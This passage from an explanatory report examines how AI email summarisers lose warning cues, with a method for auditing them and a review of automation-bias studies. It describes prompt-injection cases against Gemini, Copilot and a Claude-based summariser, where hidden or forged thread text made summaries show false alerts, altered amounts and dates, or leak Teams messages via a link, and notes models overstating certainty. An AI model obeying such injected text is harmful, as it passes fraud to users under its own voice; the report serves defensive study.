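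In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens with science. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and several versions of Claude. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is".

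For the full articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times the odds for the article itself (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71) and 4.85 times the odds for medical experts' summaries of the same articles (3.06 to 7.70). These ratios compare odds, not percentages. For instance, if 20% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

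The models differed a great deal. On the abstracts, the odds of a broader conclusion than the original's were about twice as high for all the models together and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3, while none of the Claude versions differed significantly from the originals. The measure counts even a change of tense, and the researchers didn't judge whether the broader conclusion was justified, so the results include changes that would mislead nobody as well as some that would mislead a doctor.

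Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from science papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. When rewriting a scientific finding as news, GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini raised it more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it more often, so designers can't assume that every model tends to make claims sound more certain.

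Newspaper style probably encourages bold wording, and Belem and colleagues found less distortion in other tasks. When five smaller models summarised or rewrote whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. For radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the claims.

Models may also accept sweeping claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific statements higher than scientists or laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for science reporting, whereas the human respondents clearly did not.

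Simple fixes have given mixed results. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose by a factor of 1.90. Belem and colleagues used a set of instructions that included keeping the original certainty, which reduced distortion in the news task from 64% to 42% on average. Results also conflict for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of zero, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion there. A vendor who says that a prompt or setting has solved the problem should be able to show results for the current model on real email.

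These studies provide less evidence about how requests become instructions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models, no more than 5% of summaries turned a description into a recommendation, and the reverse was about as common. A task list turns every message into an instruction because its format requires it.

### Scam messages in Apple's summaries

The best-known examples of these losses in real messages come from Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which summarises notifications and emails. It also prioritises some of them. Apple says this moves "time-sensitive messages to the top of your inbox", and a scam with a deadline can easily look time-sensitive.

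The first complaints came from people testing an early version. In August 2024, Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) reported that several Reddit users had seen the Mail app mark phishing emails as priority. Its explanation, a guess based on the results, was that the software judged emails by their text alone and ignored the sender's address. If so, the address never reached the model.

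The problem remained after the public release. Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) describes a pseudonymous iPhone user who received a scam email about Australian income tax. The phone marked it as a priority and summarised it as a sum of tax "pending preparation for Lodgement". Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, posted a similar alert that described a scam email as being for security purposes. Another user posted a neat summary of a text message supposedly from the US Postal Service.

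Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries may make people more likely to fall for scams, because they remove signs of legitimacy and make all messages look the same. De Silva also thinks summaries create more work, since a careful reader still has to read the originals.

Apple didn't reply to Crikey. That week, after complaints about false summaries of BBC headlines, it had told the BBC that it would update the feature to make clear when a text was a summary. Such a label shows people that the wording isn't the sender's, but not who the sender was or what the original wording looked like, so it restores none of the missing cues.

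These reports come from a handful of users and don't show how often Apple's software marked scams as priority or whether anyone lost money as a result. The people who posted screenshots had all recognised the scam, in Steve's case because the summary still sounded odd. Anyone the summaries fooled wouldn't have known there was a scam to post. To find out how often a product removes cues, someone has to compare a planned sample of messages with their summaries.

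### How to run a cue audit

A cue audit checks which cues in the original messages survive in the summary. It needs only an account with the feature switched on and permission to use the messages, not access to the vendor's model.

1. Sample the messages. Include ordinary genuine emails, known frauds and honest mistakes, such as a wrong amount from a real supplier. Keep the complete originals, with addresses, times, attachments and earlier messages in the thread. Use test accounts for the frauds if there is any risk that somebody will act on them.
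2. List the cues in each message before anyone sees its summary, since a fluent summary can influence what seems worth listing. Ask the recipient to help, because an outsider can't know that Dana writes "Hi Sam".
3. Generate the summaries in the product itself, with its normal settings and a realistic inbox. Ranking and merging depend on the other messages, so a summary of an isolated email may look different. Run some messages several times, as the output can vary, and record the date and the version.
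4. Have two people independently code each cue as kept, weakened, lost or invented. A cue is weakened if part of it remains, for instance if "may have been paid twice" becomes "reported duplicate payment". It is invented if it appears only in the summary. Code what is visible on the screen where the user would act, and note separately what one click would reveal.
5. Report the results by type of cue and separately for good and bad messages. The survival rate is the number of cues kept, divided by the number kept, weakened or lost. Count the invented ones separately, as they were never in the message.

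The coders will disagree, especially about tone and certainty. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coders should therefore practise on a few messages and settle their definitions before they start. With two coders, an auditor can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

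If the coders agree on 85% of the cues and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63. A low kappa for one type of cue means that type's survival rate is unreliable, even if the overall kappa is high.

If 10 out of 50 unfamiliar addresses survive the summary, the survival rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 addresses, the margin is about half that. Fifty addresses are enough to show that a product nearly always hides them, but not to compare two similar products.

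For Sam's email and the line "Pay Northgate invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) by noon Monday", the audit would look like this:

| Cue | Type | Code | How it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to pay | Request | Kept | |
| Invoice number | Request | Kept | |
| Amount | Request | Kept | |
| Deadline | Request | Kept | |
| Dana's name | Provenance | Lost | The request became an instruction |
| Lookalike address | Provenance | Lost | Not shown |
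| Sent at 23:40 on a Sunday | Provenance | Lost | Not shown |
| "Kindly" instead of "Hi Sam" | Oddity | Lost | Rewriting |
| New bank account | Oddity | Lost | Selection |
| Phone out of order | Oddity | Lost | Selection |
| "Northgate" stated as the payee | Provenance | Invented | |

One coder might argue that the deadline is weakened, because the list doesn't show that the deadline arrived late on Sunday night. The coders should record disagreements like this, because they show where one cue depends on another.

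The summary kept all four details of the request and none of the six cues about provenance or oddity. The overall survival rate of 4 out of 10 doesn't show this difference. A vendor could truthfully call the summary accurate, even though it removes every cue that would have made Sam pick up the phone.

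## Check what a hostile sender can put into the summary

A summary can omit warning signs by accident, but a hostile sender can also add false reassurance to it, because the assistant builds the summary from text the sender wrote. The sender's claims then appear as if the assistant had written them, in the same format as the other items, so a reader who would doubt them in a stranger's email may trust them in the summary.

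A hostile sender can put content into the summary through prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that changes what an AI system does when it reads the message. A language model receives both the developer's instructions and the email as text, so it can mistake part of the email for an instruction. In a cue audit, anything in the summary that comes from text only the AI could see counts as invented.

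### False alerts from Gemini and Copilot

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0din, Mozilla's programme for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The researcher's test email contained text that the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarise the email, the summary ended with a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call. The warning appeared to come from Google. The email needed no link or attachment, two of the things that wary readers look for.

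0din rated the risk moderate, because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but each recipient still had to ask for a summary and act on it. Gmail now shows thread summaries by default in many accounts, so some users no longer need to ask. Google replied that it had updated its models to recognise such prompts and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Tom's Guide reported that Google also said it had no evidence of real attacks of this kind.

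The security company Permiso found a similar problem in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places to get a summary: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the email, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. When the injected text was obvious, Copilot detected it and refused to summarise the email. Longer and more natural emails gave mixed results. The Outlook button sometimes let through parts of the attacker's text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it followed the attacker's instructions in some mail programs. Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

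In Permiso's demonstration, that text was a security alert with a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put them in the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent the messages outside the company. An auditor has to test every place where a product offers summaries, because a safe result in one doesn't mean the others are safe.

Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished releasing fixes on 11 March. In its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged that a malicious email could make Copilot "present authoritative-looking phishing messages" and told customers they needed to take action to be protected. On 16 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in the flaw's public record.

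Permiso calls the danger "trust transfer", meaning that users trust the summary panel more than the email behind it. This is plausible, but Permiso tested Copilot's behavior and offers no data on users' behavior.

### A changed amount and date

A reader might question a password warning at the end of a summary of a supplier's email, but a wrong number in an otherwise normal summary is harder to notice. Ben Gibney of X-Labs, the security company Forcepoint's research team, tested this in August 2026. His report, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes two versions of an email about a meeting and an invoice. They looked virtually identical in Outlook, but one contained 472 hidden characters, which made up nearly half of the text sent to the model.

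Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarise each version ten times.

| What the summary contained | Ordinary email (of 10) | Altered email (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of 46,200 euros | 0 | 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 | 10 |
| Name of a person in the real email | 10 | 0 |
| Real deadline of 21 August | 10 | 0 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the altered summaries mentioned a second version or showed any sign of conflict, which was the purpose of the hidden instruction. Someone who checked the original would have found the right amount, but the summary gave them no reason to check. A false amount alone doesn't send money to an attacker, but someone who can change the amount can presumably change the bank account too.

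### A forged message in plain view

The August test combined hidden text with an instruction to the model, so it couldn't show whether an attacker needs both. Gibney separated them in a second test, which Forcepoint published on 28 September. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that forged content in an email thread can change the summary even when no text is hidden and none of it resembles a command.

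The genuine part of each test email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for 8,650 euros. Below it, the researchers added what looked like a second message in the same thread, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject. This forged message gave the amount as 46,200 euros and the date as 3 September. It was visible in two of the six emails and hidden in one of two ways in the other four. Half of the emails also contained an explicit instruction to the AI.

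The researchers ran each email through the summariser ten times. All 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, according to 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a report on a Japanese security news site. Ten of those summaries came from the email that had the forgery in plain view and contained no instruction. When the instruction was present, the summaries omitted all four correct facts that the researchers tracked, whereas some correct details could remain beside the false ones without it.

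The mail program records who sent a real message and when, but a message quoted inside another email is only text. The person sending that email can type anything there, including a sender's name and a date. According to Gibney, the forged header lines were enough to indicate to the model which information was newer. Using the latest figure is sensible when summarising a real thread, but the model mistakenly treated quoted text as a real message.

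The summariser's design can make this mistake more likely. Gibney attributes the August result partly to a program that joined the email's real headers and its body into a single piece of text. A model given this text cannot reliably tell a header that the mail system recorded from one that the sender typed.

Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the user can see. That should have stopped the August attack, but it wouldn't stop a forgery in the visible text. Searching for phrases that sound like commands wouldn't catch such a forgery either. Gibney also recommends separating the headers from the body, which addresses the confusion more directly. A program could also check whether the quoted message exists in the user's mailbox, though many genuine forwarded messages won't be there.

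The researchers didn't test people, so the experiment doesn't show that someone reading the plain-view email would have done better. But that reader would at least have had two different amounts in front of them, and could have noticed that both came in one email from one sender.

The result of 60 out of 60 is weaker than it sounds because the runs repeated six emails at temperature zero, where summaries of the same email should come out almost the same. The 60 runs are therefore closer to six observations, and all six emails use the same story about one invoice. Each test used one model, one mail program and synthetic emails. Gibney expects other models to behave similarly in an equally unprotected system, but hasn't shown it.

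The system also had no safeguards. Gibney calls the August version "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built". Forcepoint sells security products, so it benefits when such results alarm people, although it was open about these limits. The tests are good evidence that a careless developer can build a summariser that fails every time on a given email, but they can't be used to estimate how often the summaries in Gmail or Outlook would fail.

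A buyer can check a real product for this weakness, without hiding anything, by sending a test account an email that quotes an earlier message with a different amount. The buyer then checks whether the summary includes both amounts and what source it gives for each. If the summary presents the quoted amount as settled fact, or as something the quoted person actually sent, coders should record invented provenance.

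### Forged threads in real fraud

Fraudsters already use forged email threads to deceive people. SecurityInfoWatch reported that Trustmi, which sells protection against payment fraud, found 193 incidents that combined a fabricated thread with a fake invoice. This was the most common of the nine patterns Trustmi tracked in the first half of 2026. The thread is meant to make the payment look already reviewed and approved.

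Microsoft (2026) analysed a campaign whose emails appeared to continue a conversation between the target company's chief executive and ServiceNow, a software company. The forged thread contradicted itself, because the chief executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice directly to the recipient, but in the latest message the invoice came from the chief executive. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, describes other problems with messages from the same lookalike domain. One showed a real employee's name but came from an unrelated address, and replies would have gone to another domain. The messages in the forged thread also lacked timestamps.

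Readers could have noticed all of these cues in the original thread. A task list could easily reduce it to "Pay ServiceNow invoice (approved by CEO)", which would omit every cue and add an approval that never happened. The attacker wouldn't need to know that the recipient uses an assistant.

Some attackers now target AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report that Sublime Security published on 26 October 2026 about an invoice fraud campaign that included prompt injection. The emails typically went to financial controllers, with invoices for around 88,000 dollars and a soon-to-expire 10% discount. They appeared to come from the company's own co-founders or chief executives and included forged reply chains. They also contained text, invisible to people, aimed at AI agents that summarise email or act on it.

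There is much less evidence that such attacks succeed. The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far. The true number could be higher, because someone who acts on an altered summary may never learn that it didn't match the email.

### Google's security notices

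Google tries to filter out malicious text before Gemini writes a summary. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers trained to detect malicious instructions in emails and files. If the classifiers flag everything the user asked about, Gemini gives no answer, and if they flag only some of it, Gemini leaves that part out. Gemini also replaces suspicious links with the words "suspicious link removed".

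According to Google's current help page for administrators, the user gets one of two notices. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" means that some messages were suspicious. "A security risk was identified and blocked" means that all of them were, or that the conversation contained an attempted prompt injection.

Excluding a message stops the assistant from repeating the attacker's words in its own voice, and the notice tells the user that the summary is incomplete. But the notice doesn't identify the message, its sender or what the attacker wanted. If Sam saw the first notice above a summary of ten emails, he or she couldn't tell whether the missing one was from "Dana" or from a stranger without looking through the inbox, where an email with hidden instructions can look ordinary. Detectors also make mistakes, so the missing message could be a genuine bill.

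Users can also easily mistake a summary without a notice for one whose claims Google has checked. Google gives suspicious links and malicious prompts as examples of threats. The fake email to Sam contains neither, since it has no link and tries to deceive Sam rather than the AI. The same is true of the September email with the forged message in plain view. Google's classifiers may catch more than these examples, and Gmail's phishing filter provides separate protection.

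On its help page for users, Google recommends caution with content from unknown senders and asks people to report deceptive messages. That advice is harder to follow when a summary doesn't show who the sender is. Both help pages describe what happens when a user asks Gemini for a summary, but they don't specify whether AI Inbox, which prepares its list without being asked, shows the same notices.

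Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google's teams collect new attacks, generate variations on them, and run them against Gmail and other programs with and without each defence. Gavish reports that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions has reduced the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rate before or after. A buyer would need those figures to know how often a hostile email still gets through, and would also need to know the share of genuine emails that the same defences exclude.

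## Estimate how far readers rely on the summary

A lost cue does harm only if the reader doesn't open the original. One click would bring back the cues missing from Sam's list. To judge how much a summary's gaps matter, a designer has to estimate how often people act without opening the original. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, in which people work with an aid that is usually right and researchers plant a few errors.

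Automation bias leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and commission errors, where they do something wrong because they followed the aid's instructions. Sam would make both by paying the fake invoice from the task list, since the list includes an instruction to pay but leaves out the new bank account.

### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a much-cited experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced each event and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

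The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

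On average, the students with the aid underestimated it, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also felt they were trying as hard as the other group. A warning under a summary that AI can make mistakes would add little to what these students already knew, so it may not get many people to check.

### Attention and experience

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments like this one and explained the errors largely by attention. People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the simulator. Someone who clears a task list between meetings is probably in a similar position. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency among experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

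Experience gives readers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did much better, but their accuracy still fell by almost half, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

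Seeing the whole image did not protect the radiologists, and opening the original email may not protect Sam either. Someone who has already read "Pay Northgate" may open the email to find the bank details rather than to check whether Dana wrote it.

### Doctors who use a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

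Doctors given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the gap on the altered cases was about twice as large.

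The trial measured scores, so it doesn't show what share of the planted errors the doctors caught. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap could come from good advice raising scores.

An experiment with 223 health professionals did have that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This is a reason to worry about merged items in a task list, because checking one that combines four threads means reading all four, while an item from a single email takes one click to check.

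Biro and colleagues (2025) studied primary-care doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, a task much closer to email. Most of the doctors missed significant errors in the drafts, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The drafts resemble the replies that Gmail's AI Inbox prepares for users to approve. They are less like a to-do item, because a doctor who signs a reply has a strong reason to read it closely.

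### People who supervise AI agents

When an AI agent finishes a task and reports back, its user has to decide whether the result is right. A user reading a task list makes a similar decision, because they judge finished work without having seen the assistant do it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the functions were correct. Two failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. The other two passed the check but contained a planted defect. For example, one added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't prove the code was right.

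Participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects (61%) unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required check, but many of these efforts couldn't have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, the participant did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, the participant's own test revealed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it. Sam could also choose a check that can't expose the problem, by opening the email only to confirm the amount and the deadline.

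The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If email is similar, knowing how Northgate does business will help Sam more than knowing how the assistant works.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs of the aquarium question, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

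In the last of the three studies, participants imagined returning to a task the agent had finished. They had a record of its steps, with screenshots, and about five minutes to decide whether its answer was right. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%). With a redesigned display that listed the agent's assumptions, they again accepted 11 of 24, but with more confidence.

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. "Pay Northgate invoice 4471" will seem reasonable to Sam too, because Sam pays Northgate's invoices all the time.

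### How often people open the email

A vendor can easily log how often users open the email behind a summary, but published figures are hard to find. The nearest measure comes from a field experiment that Microsoft ran between September 2023 and October 2024, described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise emails among many other things. The researchers followed everyone's work for six months through the software's logs.

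A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that the average worker spent three hours a week reading email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 12 minutes, or 7%, because people opened fewer emails and spent less time on each. Those who used Copilot at least once a week saved half an hour. Workers with Copilot replied to as many conversations as colleagues without it, and did so somewhat faster.

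This is good evidence that an AI assistant can reduce how much email people open. It doesn't show how often they open the source of a summary, because they could have read a summary of an unopened email or ignored it. The steady number of replies suggests that they weren't neglecting their work, but it doesn't show whether they missed signs of fraud, because a worker who is deceived also replies promptly. Copilot also worked alongside an ordinary inbox at that time, and a task list that replaced the inbox could reduce opening by much more than 7%.

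### When relying on the list is sensible

The simulator results also support the case for trusting an aid. Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, and students without it averaged 83.68, so a student who wanted the highest score was right to use it. By subtraction, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong.

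People also seem to decide deliberately how much to check. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or when the AI had been doing well. Someone who accepts a summarised meeting reminder without opening the email may be making a reasonable judgement that little is at stake.

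But the simulator score gives every event the same weight. If a mistake on one of the 12 events did twice as much damage as any other mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. A fraudulent payment can do thousands of times as much damage as a missed reminder.

Suppose, as before, that 1 in 200 payment requests is a fraud. Suppose also that Sam takes half a minute to open a request and that, if it is a fraud, opening it gives Sam an even chance of preventing a loss of 8,400 euros. Opening all 200 requests takes 100 minutes and saves 4,200 euros on average. If Sam's time costs 25 euros an hour, opening every request saves more than it costs as long as more than about 1 in 20,000 is a fraud. Opening meeting reminders for the same 100 minutes would save almost nothing.

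The argument for trusting a reliable aid also depends on what the aid is reliable at. In the experiments, the aid was wrong. In Sam's case, the list is accurate about the request, but the request itself is false. Sam could easily mistake a year of accurate summaries for evidence that the next invoice is genuine, when it is good evidence only that the next summary will be accurate.

Another objection is that laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem. Planted errors were far more common in these experiments than fraud is in most people's email, and none of the tasks was quite like reading a task list.

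| Experiment | How often the aid was wrong | Main differences from reading a task list |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 of 100 events | Students had seconds to respond, and the instruments were on the same screen. |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms | Radiologists always saw the original image. |
| Trial of doctors in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases, for half of the doctors | Doctors had the full case and over ten minutes for each. |
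| Dissanayake and colleagues | 4 of 6 functions, 2 of them without any visible sign | Participants worked on each function for several minutes and could test it. |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Half of the answers | The researchers asked people to judge whether each answer was right. |

These experiments plant so many errors that the total number of mistakes is much higher than it would be in an ordinary week of email. It is less clear that participants miss a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work. Low stakes probably make them careless, and one of the programmers said they would have checked more on a serious task. But participants also know that their work is being studied, and frequent errors give them reasons to stay alert.

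A user whose task list has been right for months has no recent errors to remind them that the agent can be wrong. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous function had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is tentative evidence that alertness can fade quickly.

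Participants also got feedback that email users rarely get. They saw their results after three functions, whereas Sam would learn of the mistake only when the real Northgate asked why nobody had paid. The share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of this improvement.

For these reasons, a designer shouldn't use 41% or 61% in a risk estimate as the share of frauds that readers will miss. The experiments do justify assuming that many people, including those with training and experience, will act on a plausible item without making a check that could expose the problem. The makers of a particular product can measure how often this happens in it.

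### Signs a product team can measure

The opening rate is the share of items whose source the user opens. A team should calculate it separately for each type of item, because the overall rate can be much higher than the rate for risky items. Suppose staff in an accounts department see 1,000 items in a month and open the source for 400. If 50 of the items are payments and staff open the source for only 10 of those, the overall rate is 40% but the rate for payments is 20%.

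The team also needs to know the share of actions that people take without first opening the source. Opening the email after paying is too late, so the log should record when the original appears on the screen. The read mark is unreliable because Gmail's "Mark all as read" button can set it without anyone opening the email. Some payments made without opening the email will be safe, for instance because the clerk checked the bank details in the accounting system, so the figure is most useful for deciding which actions to look at more closely.

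Both rates are worth tracking over a user's first months. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who examined the AI's work at first but stopped once it was clearly "doing a good job". If many users do the same, the opening rate will start high and then fall, so a test in the first week will make the product look safer than it is.

The time people take before acting is another sign of how far they rely on the summary. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the functions whose hidden defect they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they left unfixed. Part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the figures don't show that slower people notice more. A team can still use time to find actions that were too fast for the user to have read anything, such as a payment made two seconds after opening the email. It should compare each user with their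 own usual speed on the same type of item.

Clicks and typing are a poor measure of care. Participants in the coding experiment went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the hidden defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have spent the extra time reading and thinking. The eye movements and heart and breathing measures recorded by their smart glasses and watches didn't reliably distinguish the successes from the failures, so a team with only ordinary software logs loses little by not having them.

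A team would learn very little from asking users how confident they feel, because people were so confident about the defects they missed. It would learn more by asking users how thoroughly they checked an item and comparing each answer with that user's usual rating. On a five-point scale, the 16 participants who fixed one hidden defect and left the other rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on average for the defect they fixed.

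## Weigh the lost cues against the attention saved

An original email contains more cues than its summary, but people benefit only from the cues they notice, and with a full inbox they may notice very few. A task list should therefore be compared with what the same people would have caught in their inbox on an ordinary day. They could catch more with a list that includes a good warning.

### What hurried readers miss

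Microsoft reports that the average worker receives 117 emails a day and skims most of them in under 60 seconds. In several experiments in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), even participants whose only task was to judge emails detected phishing at close to chance level, though they rated the task as easy and themselves as good at it. A heavy email load and a low share of phishing, both normal at work, influenced their judgements.

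Distraction adds to the problem. *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) describes research led by Xuecong Lu in which people judged emails while doing something else. Holding a lot in memory made them worse at noticing subtle warning signs, according to McMaster University's *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*. Binghamton University reports that phishing messages threatening a loss were the hardest to detect.

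The original can also mislead a reader who pays attention. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)*, people rated 35 AI-written emails as realistic and not very suspicious. Emails worried them less when they were more personal (correlation of −0.49) and when the sender seemed more credible (−0.44). A dry line in a task list leaves out the threats, the flattery and the references to the reader's own work, so it should put less pressure on the reader. This is an inference, and leaving out a threat can also remove what would have made the reader suspicious.

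Rozema and Davis found that training made no detectable difference to how often employees clicked on phishing links, so companies can't easily train people to read better. That strengthens the case for using software to detect some problems.

### Checks that software can make

Software can check every sender's address against a record, which few people do. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identifies the organisation a sender claims to represent and compares the sender's domain with that organisation's official email domains. If the domain doesn't match and the email asks the reader to do something, the program raises an alarm. The check usually takes about 0.05 seconds.

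PiMRef caught 91% of the phishing emails in one collection and 93% in another, and wrongly flagged 25 of 2,103 genuine emails (1.2%). On a larger set of 90,155 genuine emails, it wrongly flagged 0.28%. Many of these false alarms had an innocent cause, such as a US tax newsletter being sent from a mailing service instead of the tax authority's own domain.

The program would probably miss the email to Sam. Its list began with 3,650 identities, and a small supplier like Northgate is unlikely to be among them, although a company can add its own. The email also names only Dana, so the program would need a record of where Dana works. An assistant with access to Sam's mailbox could find Dana's employer from her earlier emails, check that those all came from a different address than this one, and compare the new bank account with the one on past invoices. It could do this for every invoice, at any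 hour.

### Summaries and warnings that explain the danger

Kashapov, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Email Summarization to Assist Users in Phishing Identification*, designed a summary meant to make people more suspicious where they should be. Their system shortened an email to about a fifth of its length, largely in the email's own words. Below the summary it listed persuasion triggers, such as authority and scarcity, and the actions the sender wanted, such as clicking a link, followed by an overall verdict.

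In their worked example, a fake antivirus notice, the system found three of six possible triggers and two suspicious requests, and rated the email "VERY LIKELY" to be phishing. Some of the words it labelled as authority came from a standard confidentiality footer, which many genuine company emails have. The system analysed only the email's body, so it couldn't have detected a lookalike address. A summary of Sam's 19-word email would also have had little room for warnings, since a fifth of 19 words is less than four. Kashapov and colleagues left user studies for later, so the design shows what a protective summary might contain but provides no evidence that it protects anyone.

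PiMRef's developers tested only 20 people, who each judged five phishing emails and five genuine ones. Half saw only the emails, and the other half also saw PiMRef's explanations, which highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the email asked for.

| | Emails alone | Emails with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 69% | 92% |
| Average time per email | 50 seconds | 37 seconds |

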